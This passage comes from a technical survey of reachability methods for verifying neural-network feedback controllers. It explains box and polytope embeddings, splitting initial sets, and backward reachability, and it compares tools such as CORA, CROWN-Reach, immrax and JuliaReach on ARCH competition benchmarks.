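| Range on each face | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Substitution before taking ranges | 0.262 | 0.149 |
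| Smallest box around the true set | 0.113 | 0.076 |

The face range fixes x₂ but still lets x₁ take different values in the plant and the controller, so it adds the sizes of their terms, x₁ and −3x₁, even though these terms partly cancel. The error that remains after substitution comes from wrapping.

The same equations can prove safety for all time, because no trajectory leaves a box whose half-widths don't grow. Whole-box ranges never produce such a box, but face ranges produce one whenever r₁/r₂ is between 0.5 and 1.25, and substitution raises the upper limit to 2.5.

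### CROWN bounds inside the embedding

When the controller is a neural network, CROWN's linear bounds replace the feedback rule. Jafarpour and colleagues' interconnection method evaluates these bounds on each face and passes the resulting input range to the plant. Their interaction method inserts the bounds into the plant equation before computing a range, as Reach-LP does. They prove that the interaction method is at least as tight as the interconnection method if the plant is linear.

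For a nonlinear plant, the interaction method expands the equation around a corner of the box. Every state in the box is at or above the lower corner in every coordinate, so the signs of the differences are known, and the method can choose the right bound for each term. The plant's coefficients are now intervals that contain its partial derivatives, and they widen as the box grows. In a 1.5 s test on a four-state vehicle model, the interaction method was tighter at first but lost accuracy later. Intersecting its bounds with those of the interconnection method helped, as did letting the state variables vary one at a time when bounding the derivatives.

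The size of the box also depends on α, the slope of CROWN's lower bound on each neuron. On the box ±r in the halving loop, CROWN's upper bound on u is 0.5r − (0.5 + α)x. At the face x = r this equals −αr, so r′ = −αr. After 0.5 s, the box is ±1 for α = 0, ±0.78 for α = 0.5, and ±0.61 for α = 1, which is exact.

### Where boxes lose too much

In a linear loop x′ = Ax, the box's half-widths follow r′ = Mr, where M is A with its off-diagonal entries replaced by their absolute values. For the rotating square, the box grows about 535-fold per turn. Repeated boxing approaches the same growth as its steps get smaller.

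The box can grow even when the system is damped. For example, a position x₁ and a velocity x₂ under feedback might follow x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −kx₁ − dx₂. For positive k and d, every trajectory converges to zero, but M always has a positive eigenvalue, so the box grows exponentially. With k = 1, d = 2 and both half-widths initially 1, the position's half-width reaches about 76 after 10 s. Better inclusion functions cannot prevent this growth, because the bounds on each face are already exact.

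One remedy is to track additional combinations of the state variables. For TORA, Jafarpour and colleagues also bounded x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and used these bounds to tighten the box. Their tool ReachMM, the predecessor of immrax, verified TORA, cruise control, and spacecraft docking from four initial sets. It could not verify the other problems from the 2022 competition. Jafarpour and colleagues attribute these failures to long horizons and accumulated error.

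### Polytopes that follow the linearisation

Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings*, replace the box with a polytope whose faces can turn. It contains the states x with

y₁ ≤ H(x − c) ≤ y₂,

where c is a centre, the rows of H are the face directions, and the vectors y₁ and y₂ are the offsets. The centre follows an ordinary trajectory of the system, c′ = f(c). The directions follow the adjoint equation H′ = −HA, where A contains the partial derivatives of f at c.

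In a linear system, x − c changes at the rate A(x − c), so the rate of change of H(x − c) is −HA(x − c) + HA(x − c) = 0. The offsets stay constant and the polytope is exact. In the two-state example, the smallest box around the polytope has the true half-widths, 0.113 and 0.076.

In a nonlinear system, the first-order terms still cancel, leaving a remainder that grows with the square of the set's size. Each offset must move outward at least as fast as the largest remainder on its face. Harapanahalli and Coogan prove that any continuous choice of H with a bounded rate of change is sound if the offsets compensate for the change in H. The faces must also move smoothly as the offsets change, which holds if the normals of faces that meet at a point are linearly independent. A poor choice of H therefore loosens the set but doesn't invalidate it.

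Their examples contain no neural network, but immrax's 2026 competition entry combines the method with CROWN. Sasaki and colleagues report that immrax, like DiffReach, uses upper and lower bounds with the same slope, so the controller acts as a linear function plus a bounded error. In the halving loop, equal slopes require α = 0.5, so the set after 0.5 s is ±0.78. immrax used the polytope method for every reported problem except cruise control, where boxes were enough.

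### Speed and gradients

The box embedding needs one trajectory and one CROWN analysis per integration step, so it scales well with the number of state variables. Jafarpour and colleagues tested this scaling on a platoon of 50 vehicles with 200 state variables, in which a network steers only the leader. The interconnection method took 2.4 s and the interaction method 46 s. POLAR took 4,256 s, even though its model omitted the disturbances and the acceleration limits.

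immrax is written in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical functions, runs them in parallel and differentiates them. On a graphics processor it analysed 1,296 pieces of the vehicle model's initial set in 0.2 s, compared with 11 s on an ordinary processor. For a single piece, the ordinary processor was faster.

JAX can also compute the gradients of the bounds with respect to the controller's parameters. Harapanahalli and colleagues used these gradients to swing up a pendulum whose motor torque could be off by 2%. The optimiser chose a sequence of torques and two feedback gains. It penalised wide boxes and required the final ones to lie within 5° of upright. Compilation and set-up took 148 s, and 100 rounds of optimisation took 2.6 s. This controller was not a network, but Sasaki and colleagues say the same gradients can train networks to have guaranteed robustness in closed loop.

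### Continuous and sampled feedback

Neither the theory nor ReachMM requires continuous feedback, but holding the input between readings weakens the embedding. A state on the upper face may have been anywhere in the box at the last reading, so the face no longer determines the input. In the halving loop, the upper bound must allow for u = 1 throughout the period, so the enclosure is ±1.5 again.

The true reachable sets also differ. After 0.5 s, the halving loop reaches ±0.5 with a held input and ±0.607 with continuous feedback, because the held input stays at its initial value while the state shrinks. With a control period of 2.5 s, each step would multiply the state by −1.5, so the sampled loop would diverge while the continuous one still converged.

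The competition's single pendulum shows the difference in practice. The other three tools verified it with readings every 0.05 s, but immrax refuted it. The pendulum's angle starts between 1.0 and 1.175 rad and must stay in [0, 1] from 0.5 to 1 s. In immrax's counterexample, a run from the upper corner of the initial set fails to enter the safe range within 0.5 s. Both verdicts can be correct because, as in the halving loop, a held torque is based on an earlier, larger angle and may push the pendulum back faster. For a second problem, attitude control, the competition report lists immrax's verdict as falsified in its results table but as verified in its text.

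A continuous analysis can cover the sampled loop if it treats the delay as a disturbance. If the plant moves at a speed of at most v and the controller has Lipschitz constant L, the held input differs from N(x(t)) by at most L·v·δ, where δ is the sampling period. In the halving loop with δ = 0.05 s, this adds ±0.05 to the input and widens the enclosure at 0.5 s from ±0.607 to ±0.626, which contains the sampled loop's true set of ±0.599. Jafarpour and colleagues say that their interaction method needs an error bound for held inputs, but they leave the calculation to their code.

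ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, studied how the control frequency affects verification. They call their method the first for network controllers that act continuously, although Jafarpour and colleagues had published theirs a year earlier. Their test system steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, which a second network generates from the aircraft's position and heading. They divided the state space into 16,384 cells, approximated the controller in each cell by a linear function plus an error, and used CORA to compute which cells the aircraft can reach next. The table gives the share of cells from which the analysis found that the aircraft stays on the runway.

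| Control frequency | Cells found safe |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |

More frequent readings usually improve control, so the result at 100 Hz comes from the analysis, which adds error at every reading. The continuous version avoids this error because the controller is part of the differential equation.

However, the 84% figure has not been proven. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tried to confirm the error bounds with two network verifiers, but the results were inconclusive for about 80% of the cells, and most queries to one verifier timed out even with a 12-hour limit. The verifiers also found a few cells where the true error exceeded the bound by around 5%. Widening all the bounds by 10% lowered the share of safe cells only to 83%, but the bounds for most cells remained unconfirmed. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also note that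 real controllers fit neither model exactly, since their sampling rates fluctuate slightly.

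## Splitting the initial set and searching backward from unsafe states

When an analysis returns "unknown", the loop may still be safe. Two general ways to find out are to split the initial set and analyse the pieces separately, or to start from the unsafe states and compute which earlier states lead to them.

### How a cut removes error

A smaller set narrows the range of every neuron's input, so fewer ReLU neurons are unstable and polynomial approximations have smaller errors. In the halving loop, splitting the set once, at zero, fixes the sign of every neuron's input. An ordinary zonotope then gives the exact next sets, [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5], instead of the [−0.75, 0.75] it gives without the split.

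The position of the cut matters. With three equal pieces, zero lies inside the middle one, [−1/3, 1/3]. Both neurons remain unstable there, and the enclosure shrinks by only a quarter per step instead of a half. This doesn't affect the overall range for the first two steps, because the sets from the outer pieces extend further. At step 3 the middle enclosure is ±0.141, wider than the true set of ±0.125. At step 10 it is ±0.019, while the true set is ±0.001.

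However, splitting the initial set does not restore a lost dependency between variables. With separate ranges for x and u, the enclosure of the next states from [0, 1] is still [−0.5, 1].

Splitting also makes reach specifications easier to prove, because each piece can lie inside the goal set at a different moment.

### The number of pieces

The pieces of the initial set do not depend on one another, so a computer can analyse them in parallel. But dividing each of n variables into k parts gives kⁿ pieces. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* divides a square of inputs into grids from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells to bound a network's outputs. The bounds tighten with each finer grid, but the finest needs 2,500 cells for two variables.

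In the 2026 competition, the tools often divided only some of the variables. Sasaki and colleagues list these splits:

| Tool | Problem | Parts per variable | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | TORA, ReLU controller | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 | 240 |
| JuliaReach | Double pendulum, less robust controller | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 | 72 |
| JuliaReach | Unicycle | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | Single pendulum | 3 × 4 | 12 |
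| CROWN-Reach | Quadrotor | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| CROWN-Reach | Navigation, standard controller | 40 × 16 × 1 × 1 | 640 |
| CROWN-Reach | Double pendulum, less robust controller | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 | 225 |
| CROWN-Reach | Navigation, robust controller | 5 × 5 × 1 × 1 | 25 |
| CROWN-Reach | TORA, ReLU controller | 4 × 3 × 1 × 1 | 12 |
| immrax | Navigation, robust controller | 15 × 15 × 1 × 1 | 225 |

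Splitting each of the quadrotor's six uncertain variables into eight parts would have made 262,144 pieces. The counts are only a rough guide to precision, since they may not be the smallest that work. The two navigation controllers can be compared fairly because the same tool analysed both on the same task. The robust controller, trained on sets of states instead of single states, needed 25 pieces, compared with 640 for the standard controller. CORA likewise needed recursive splitting only for the standard controller.

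Splitting alone would take too long for some problems. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor's specification if the six uncertain variables start within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4. Covering the original set would take 100⁶, or 10¹², boxes of that size. Analyzing them at about 10 s each would take over 300,000 years on one computer.

In spacecraft docking, JuliaReach succeeds if both initial velocities lie within ±0.14 instead of ±0.28. The wider range is harder partly because the margin is narrow. It includes a state that starts at a speed of 0.396, where the limit is 0.403, so even a small enclosure error prevents a proof.

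### Choosing where to cut

A uniform grid also splits regions where a coarse analysis is enough. Adaptive methods split only the pieces that fail the check, and they need a rule for choosing which variable to split. The simplest rule bisects the variable with the widest range. A better rule also accounts for how strongly each variable affects the bound, which CROWN's coefficients show. Suppose the upper bound is 0.1x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ has a range of width 1 and x₂ has a range of width 0.2. The two terms vary by 0.1 and 0.4, so the better rule splits x₂ even though the range of x₁ is five times as wide.

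*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) divides the reachable set again at every time step. It computes CROWN bounds for the network on a coarse grid and subdivides each cell for the plant, so several plant computations share one network analysis.

*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) keeps this separation but chooses where and when to split along the trajectory. On a double integrator over five steps, the method took 0.83 s to enclose the states in an area of 0.0075, while ReachMM, the tool it extends, took 1.47 s and gave an area of 0.0090.

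### Splitting on neurons

A tool can also split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input, as the exact star algorithm does. The states at which a neuron switches usually form a slanted or bent surface. Splitting on the neuron follows this surface exactly, while splitting parallel to the axes can only approximate it with many small boxes.

CROWN cannot use such a split directly, because it still bounds the result over the whole box of states. In the halving loop, the second neuron is active in the half where x ≥ 0. With a lower slope of 0 for the first neuron, CROWN's lower bound on the next state for this half is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. The minimum of this bound over [−1, 1] is −0.5, at x = −1, which is outside this half.

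An extension called β-CROWN adds the missing condition. Since x ≥ 0 in this half, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression, so (0.5 − β)x is also a valid lower bound. At β = 0.5, this bound equals 0 everywhere, which is the exact minimum. The verifier optimises β together with the slopes α.

Neurons with curved activation functions have no single switching point, so *BernBRS* divides a neuron's input range into a narrow middle interval and the parts on either side. It divides each later neuron's range only where all earlier neurons are in their middle intervals. For p neurons, this gives two side pieces per neuron and one piece where all are in the middle, or 2p + 1 in total. Dividing every neuron's range independently would give 3^p pieces, which for ten neurons is 59,049 rather than 21.

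### Branch and bound in the closed loop

Branch and bound searches the initial set one piece at a time. It computes bounds for a piece and discards the piece if the bounds prove that the specification holds there. If it finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise, it cuts the piece in two and continues with both parts. Network verifiers have long used this method for networks alone, and CLIPPER applies it to the whole control loop, unrolled over several control periods.

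CLIPPER can split the initial set, a neuron's input range in any period, or the state at an intermediate step. It computes the gradient of the bound with respect to every candidate in one backward pass, then picks the candidate with the largest gradient and splits it near the middle of its range. This rule doesn't account for the width of the range, and Akinwande and colleagues leave more refined rules to future work.

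Cutting at an intermediate step requires extra computation. Bounds for one cell hold only for trajectories that pass through it, so CLIPPER restarts its forward analysis from each cell. Akinwande and colleagues compared this with cutting only the initial set, using 96 pieces in both cases. Intermediate cuts reduced the final set's volume by a factor of 1.4 on the unicycle, taking 25% longer, and by a factor of 1.7 on attitude control, taking 15% longer.

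On discrete-time versions of the 2025 competition problems, CLIPPER proved six of the eight specifications that hold. The quadrotor and spacecraft docking remained unsolved.

### Starting from the unsafe states

Suppose a robot passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A convex set that contains both groups of trajectories also contains the obstacle, so forward analysis with a single convex set cannot prove safety even if every trajectory is safe. Splitting the initial set can separate the two groups, but tracing backward from the obstacle avoids the problem altogether.

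The backward reachable set of an obstacle contains all states from which the controller steers the plant into it. The loop is safe if the initial set overlaps neither the obstacle nor its backward sets for any number of steps up to the horizon. If the controller always avoids the obstacle, the exact backward set is empty and the analysis can stop early. In *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober, Everett and How (2022) used this method to prove a linearised ground robot safe after two forward reachability tools had failed to do so.

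For a plant without a network, switching from forward to backward analysis takes only a change of variables. A network is harder to reverse because many inputs can give the same output. ReLU outputs 0 for every input that is negative or 0, so an output of 0 could have come from infinitely many inputs. A layer's weight matrix may also have no inverse, for instance if the layer has fewer neurons than the one before it. The true backward set can therefore be large, bent or split into several parts.

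### Backward sets without inversion

The method of Rober and colleagues never inverts the network. For each step backward, it finds a region that must contain the answer and analyses the network forward over that region:

1. Ignore the network and allow any control input within the actuator's limits. Compute a box around all states that could then reach the target in one step.
2. Use CROWN to bound the control input over this box by linear functions of the state.
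3. Compute a box around the states for which some input between these bounds leads to the target.

For a linear plant, steps 1 and 3 each require solving two linear programs per state variable. The result becomes the target for the next step backward.

In the halving loop, let the target be [0.2, 0.3] and the input limits [−1, 1]. The true backward set is [0.4, 0.6]. Since x_k = x_{k+1} − 0.5u_k, step 1 gives [−0.3, 0.8]. Over this box, CROWN can return

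−0.727x − 0.218 ≤ u ≤ −1.273x + 0.218,

and step 3 gives [0.25, 0.643].

This is an over-approximation, or outer set, which contains every state that reaches the target and some that don't. For example, it contains 0.3, which moves to 0.15 and misses the target. An outer set is the right choice for an obstacle, because any state outside it is certain to avoid the obstacle.

Showing that the system reaches a target requires an under-approximation, or inner set, which contains only states that reach it. The analysis computes one by changing "some input" in step 3 to "every input", which gives [0.486, 0.525] in the example. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) had already derived a formula for such inner sets. Inner sets can't be used to prove safety, since they may omit states that lead to an obstacle.

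Much of the error comes from the large box in step 1. A later method, DRIP, repeats steps 2 and 3 with the latest outer set as the new box. In the example, no neuron changes sign over [0.25, 0.643], so the second round gives exactly [0.4, 0.6]. Rober and colleagues instead solved more linear programs to refine the sets from several steps, which reduced the excess by up to 88%.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) handles nonlinear plants with OVERT's mixed-integer encoding of the plant and the network. The method also requires the user to specify which states are physically possible. Without a speed limit, for example, the backward sets would include distant positions from which only an impossibly fast vehicle could hit the obstacle.

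### Exact sets and two-sided bounds

Zhang and Xu use hybrid zonotopes to avoid inversion. They compute the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t), where x₁ is an initial state and x_t is the state it leads to. Restricting x_t to the target and projecting onto x₁ gives the exact backward set for a ReLU loop. In the halving loop, the pairs after one step are (x, 0.5x), and requiring 0.5x to lie in [0.2, 0.3] leaves x in [0.4, 0.6]. The forward computation has to cover every state of interest, not just a small initial set, so more neurons are likely to be unstable.

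*BernBRS* computes inner and outer approximations of the set of states that reach the target in one run, for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. It computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's output over each piece of the input space. It adds pieces that are certain to reach the target to both approximations and discards those certain to miss it. For an undecided piece, it uses the bounds to find an inner and an outer part, and further splitting narrows the gap between them. One test uses a linearised model of the Half-Cheetah, a running robot, in closed loop. The guarantee applies to this model, and only experiments connect the result to the original simulator.

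### FABRIC

A backward step usually takes more computation than a forward step, because it contains the forward problem and starts from a larger region. FABRIC therefore divides the horizon into a long forward part of F steps and a short backward part of B steps. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* gives two conditions for the point where they meet:

- To prove that the loop avoids the unsafe set, the forward sets up to step F must not overlap it. The set at step F must also not overlap any outer backward set of the unsafe set for up to B steps.
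- To prove that the loop reaches the goal, the forward set at step F must lie entirely inside an inner backward set of the goal for B steps.

If the system is subject to disturbances, the outer set must include every state that some disturbance could drive into the unsafe set, and the inner set can include only states that reach the goal under every disturbance.

For outer sets, FABRIC extends DRIP to nonlinear plants. It starts with the whole operating domain, bounds the backward set with mixed-integer programs, and repeats this over the resulting box until the volume stops shrinking noticeably. The experiments compare this with the mixed-integer method of Rober and colleagues over five backward steps. These are the volumes for the medium-sized controllers:

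| System | Rober and colleagues | FABRIC's outer set |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.139 (1.1 s) | 0.041 (5.2 s) |
| Unicycle | 1,700 (4,981 s) | 42 (125 s) |
| Attitude control | 373,000 (1,903 s) | 125 (1,060 s) |

The older method's set for attitude control fills 63% of the operating domain, so it excludes little. The older method often exceeded the experiment's time limit of 900 s per solver call, which accounts for part of the gap.

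The most successful of three methods for computing inner sets samples states from the outer set and keeps those whose computed forward sets lie in the goal. It then fits a large box inside the convex hull of these samples. Checking the samples does not guarantee that the states between them reach the goal, so a forward analysis of the whole box has to confirm this. The earlier tool BURNS found a larger inner set for TORA, but none with nonzero volume for the unicycle or attitude control.

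The final experiment compares FABRIC with forward analysis alone. One forward run checks both specifications, while FABRIC needs a separate backward analysis for each.

| System and controller | Steps, F + B | Forward only | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, medium | 15 + 5 | 2.2 s | 10.1 s | 6.6 s |
| Unicycle, medium | 47 + 3 | 1,158 s | 261 s | 260 s |
| Unicycle, large | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
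| Attitude control, medium | 8 + 2 | 5,823 s | 7,350 s | 3,459 s |

For the unicycle, FABRIC is 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast, even counting both of its runs. Replacing three of the fifty steps saved most of the time, which suggests that the last few steps account for most of the forward analysis's running time. For attitude control, FABRIC speeds up the avoid proof but takes nearly twice as long for both proofs together. Both runs begin with the same forward analysis, so reusing it would reduce these total times.

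The published operating domain for the unicycle allows speeds only up to 1, although the car starts at 1.5. If the experiments used this domain, the backward sets leave out faster states, and the proof that the car avoids the unsafe states is valid only if the car has slowed to a speed within the domain by step 47.

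## How the tools compare in tightness and speed

The tools differ in the sets they store, the controllers and plants they accept, and how much information they carry from one control period to the next. The table draws on tool summaries by Wang and colleagues and by Sasaki and colleagues, and on the method descriptions above. RINO, not covered above, encloses trajectories in Taylor series in time with interval coefficients.

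| Tool | Sets | Activation functions | Plants | Does dependency cross control periods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | star sets | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | linear in discrete time, nonlinear through CORA | only for linear plants, until stars merge |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models | differentiable only | nonlinear, hybrid | yes, until shrink wrapping |
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models | any continuous | nonlinear, hybrid | yes, except in the remainder |
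| JuliaReach | Taylor models (plant), zonotopes (network) | any continuous | nonlinear | among state variables, not between state and input |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | any continuous | linear, nonlinear | partly, since order reduction discards some |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models (plant), linear bounds (network) | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and others | nonlinear | yes, by its developers' account |
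| immrax | boxes, polytopes | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | nonlinear | has no control periods (continuous feedback) |
| RINO | intervals, interval Taylor series | differentiable only | nonlinear | classed as a range method |

### Three measures of tightness

The most direct measure of tightness is the width, area or volume of the computed set at a chosen time. It needs no specification and reveals small differences. The true set is usually unknown, so researchers compare the enclosure with simulated runs. These miss some reachable states, so the error looks larger than it is. Volume also depends heavily on dimension. An enclosure that is 10% too wide in each of twelve coordinates has 3.1 times the true volume. A small area also doesn't always help a proof. A rectangle 10 long and 0.001 wide has a quarter of the area of a square with sides of 0.2, but only the square fits into a safe region 1 wide.

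Another measure is the largest initial set for which the proof succeeds. Xie and Alanwar find it by bisection, repeatedly testing a width between the widest known success and the narrowest known failure. The result is useful to an engineer, but it depends on the specification and takes many runs. Bisection also assumes that if a tool succeeds on one set, it succeeds on every narrower one. This assumption held on every grid they tested.

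The competition compares the tools' verdicts, which are easy to collect but coarse, because a proof that barely succeeds counts as much as one with a wide margin.

The measures can disagree even on the halving loop. Suppose the specification forbids |x| ≥ 2 for ten steps:

| Method | Half-width at step 10, from [−1, 1] | Largest initial half-width proved safe | Verdict for [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
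| Separate ranges for x and u | 57.7 | just under 0.035 | unknown |
| Ordinary zonotope | 0.056 | just under 2 | verified |
| Polynomial zonotope | 0.009 | just under 2 | verified |
| Star set with triangles | 0.001 | just under 2 | verified |

At step 10, the ordinary zonotope is 58 times as wide as the star set. The other two measures don't distinguish them, because both enclosures are widest at the start.

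### The POLAR-Express study of 2023

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing POLAR-Express against six alternatives on a six-core computer. One alternative was a baseline they built, which passes ranges between the network verifier α,β-CROWN and the plant solver Flow*. The test set had six small systems with four controllers each, and six other problems.

The table covers 29 of the 30 cases. A conclusive verdict means the tool proved or disproved the property. The totals differ because Verisig 2.0 and RINO don't accept ReLU, and CORA and JuliaReach have no result for Mountain Car.

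| Tool | Conclusive verdicts | Cruise control | Attitude control | Spacecraft docking | Quadrotor, 12 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 29 of 29 | 2.8 s | 8.6 s | 45.5 s | 529 s |
| CORA | 25 of 28 | 3.7 s | 1.9 s | 33.5 s | unknown |
| JuliaReach | 18 of 28 | unknown | 19.9 s | 37.3 s | unknown |
| Verisig 2.0 | 13 of 17 | 1,980 s | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| RINO | 12 of 17 | 10.1 s | 121 s | crashed | crashed |
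| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | 2 of 29 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| NNV | 0 of 29 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The remaining case is a quadrotor whose controller switches between a few fixed actions. POLAR-Express verified it in 13 s and Verisig 2.0 in 961 s, while the baseline gave no verdict after three hours.

At first, only POLAR-Express verified the 12-state quadrotor over all 50 control periods. Among the tools that failed, JuliaReach's sets remained usable longest, exploding after 25 periods. The baseline failed after three periods, NNV after one, and Verisig 2.0 during the first, after almost five hours of computation. Later the same year, Ladner and Althoff's automatic refinement let CORA verify the quadrotor too.

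Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express both carry Taylor models through the network, and their reachable sets almost coincide on the small systems, but their speeds differ. On the first small system with a tanh controller, Verisig 2.0 took 62 s and POLAR-Express took 1.6 s. On the larger problems, Verisig 2.0 either produced much looser sets than POLAR-Express or completed fewer control periods.

Loose sets can also slow the analysis. On the first system with a sigmoid controller, the baseline ran for 507 s without reaching a verdict, while POLAR-Express took 0.9 s. α,β-CROWN itself is fast, but Wang and colleagues explain that a large error in one period slows the analysis of later periods. A more precise method can therefore be faster overall, even if each step takes more computation.

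The study's obvious weakness is that the developers of POLAR-Express, the winning tool, also chose the settings for all the others. They tuned each tool on each problem to produce enclosures of similar size, then compared running times. Where a tool failed, they reported the best setting they could find. Matching the sizes first is sensible, but the other tools' own developers might have found better settings. CORA was still faster than POLAR-Express on attitude control and docking.

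### When CORA's sets missed a trajectory

Wang and colleagues also found signs that CORA was unsound in two of their tests. On the 12-state quadrotor, its sets did not cover the simulated runs, so they were not over-approximations. On the small system B5, CORA's sets and simulated runs both differed from those of the other tools. The B5 result is weaker evidence, because a difference in how the model was set up could shift both.

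CORA's developers confirmed an internal bug. With the bug fixed, the quadrotor analysis failed after 20 control periods and 2,297 s. The verdicts on B5 did not change.

An unsound tool can look better than a sound one because leaving out reachable states makes its sets smaller. Checking the sets against simulations is an easy safeguard. Xie and Alanwar compared their sets with many random and corner runs and found no violations. Such a check catches large errors but could easily miss one like the 1.3·10⁻⁷ gap that Qian and Platzer found in a Flow* enclosure.

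### The 2026 competition

The ARCH competition provides newer results under more even conditions. Since 2023, each team has submitted its tool as a Docker image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, and all the tools have run on the same server. However, the teams choose their own settings, and the organisers say they do not aim to rank the tools.

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition. NNV, Verisig and POLAR did not, so the results can't show whether POLAR-Express would still lead. Sasaki and colleagues report the following results for seven of the twelve problems. A time alone means the tool verified the specification, and a dash means their report gives no result.

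| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | 66 s | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Attitude control | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s | contradictory |
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
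| Navigation, standard controller | 412 s | 135 s | not verified | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |

With each problem variant counted separately, CROWN-Reach reached a conclusive verdict on 21 of 22 and CORA on 21 of 23. Their running times differed much more. CORA was about 100 times faster on the quadrotor, while CROWN-Reach was three times faster on the standard navigation controller.

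The report lists immrax's attitude control result as falsified in its table but as verified in its text. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) have the same contradiction in the previous year's report on this category, although they write in their discussion that immrax found a counterexample. Both reports describe a violating run for the single pendulum, but neither describes one for attitude control. The task description may have added to the confusion, because it defines an unsafe set to avoid and then gives the goal as showing that the specification does not hold.

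NNV last competed in 2025, on the same problems and hardware. The table compares its times from the 2025 report with CORA's from the same year.

| Problem | NNV | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 27 s | 3.1 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 25 s | 9.7 s |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 118 s | 6.0 s |
| Single pendulum | 99 s | 3.8 s |
| Navigation, robust controller | 405 s | 2.0 s |

NNV gave no verdict on the unicycle, attitude control or the quadrotor, all of which CORA verified.

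### Why the results differ

NNV uses CORA to analyse nonlinear plants, so the gap between the two tools comes largely from how each analyses the network and connects that analysis to the plant. Only CORA preserves the dependency between state and input, so NNV has to compensate by dividing the initial set, and it needed 1,400 pieces for the single pendulum.

CROWN-Reach and the 2023 baseline are similarly comparable. Both combine CROWN-family bounds with Flow*, but only CROWN-Reach keeps the input linked to the state. Both studies test TORA with a sigmoid controller and the same initial and goal sets. The baseline returned "unknown" after 218 s, while CROWN-Reach verified the problem in 7.1 s. Different computers and settings account for some of the difference in time, but the change in verdict is consistent with keeping the input linked to the state.

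The quadrotor is the hardest test of this, since six of its variables start anywhere within ±0.4. CORA's curved sets can represent the nonlinear dependence on these variables over the whole initial box. CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds on the controller, which are loose over such a wide set, so it has to split the box into many pieces. JuliaReach loses the link between state and input in every control period, and its error grows too fast for a proof.

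Cruise control is much easier to verify because the plant is almost linear and the gap between the cars starts at least 26 m above the required distance. All four tools, including JuliaReach, verified it within about 3 s, so this result is weak evidence of how tight their bounds are.

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach succeeded on the double pendulum, but CORA failed. The equations of motion contain fractions of trigonometric functions, and all four variables start in a range 0.3 wide, so approximation errors are large. The two successful tools split the initial set. CORA's developers mention no splitting for this problem, and their run took only 5.6 s. They say they chose settings to balance precision against computing time, so CORA may have failed partly because of how much time they allowed.

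The specification for spacecraft docking is a nonlinear limit on speed that depends on the distance to the target. It can't be the only cause of the failures on this benchmark, although Sasaki and colleagues attribute them to it. JuliaReach proved that the same limit holds for half the range of initial velocities, and three tools in the 2023 study proved it for a narrower initial set. CORA's sets also grow so large on the competition's version that they would fail almost any specification.

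The two comparisons cover only tools that propagate sets forward in time. They leave out another major group, combinatorial methods, which encode the plant and network together as an optimisation problem. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* describes these methods as more precise than forward propagation but says they need much more computation.

### How far to trust the times

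Problems with the same name can differ greatly between studies. Three tools verified spacecraft docking in 2023, but no tool has done so in the competition. In the 2023 version, each position coordinate varies by 2 m and the initial velocity is fixed, with a speed 0.075 m/s below the limit. In the competition, each position coordinate varies by 36 m, the velocities also vary, and the smallest margin is only 0.007 m/s. For cruise control, the 2023 version required the cars to reach a target set under a tanh controller, and JuliaReach returned "unknown". The competition only requires a safe distance, which JuliaReach proves in half a second.

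Teams sometimes shrink the initial set when the original is too hard, and the competition's tables list these cases inconsistently. CORA's CartPole proof covers only 2.6% of the original set's volume, but the table marks the problem as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach also verified the quadrotor and docking problems for smaller sets, but its table lists both as unknown, next to times (9.5 and 7.5 s) that match the smaller-set proofs.

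A tool's reported time can depend more on how a study measures it than on the algorithm. By default, JuliaReach runs each analysis twice and reports only the second run's time. Wang and colleagues considered this unfair and reported the first run's time instead. Julia compiles functions when a program first calls them, so the first run probably includes compilation. The results in their study support this, since JuliaReach took between 16 and 21 s on all 24 cases with small systems, even though the problems vary considerably. Wang and colleagues, however, attribute most of the time to memory allocation.

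TORA with a sigmoid controller shows how much this can change a comparison:

| Tool | 2023 study | 2025 competition | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 0.5 s | – | – |
| CORA | 2.7 s | 6.0 s | 4.7 s |
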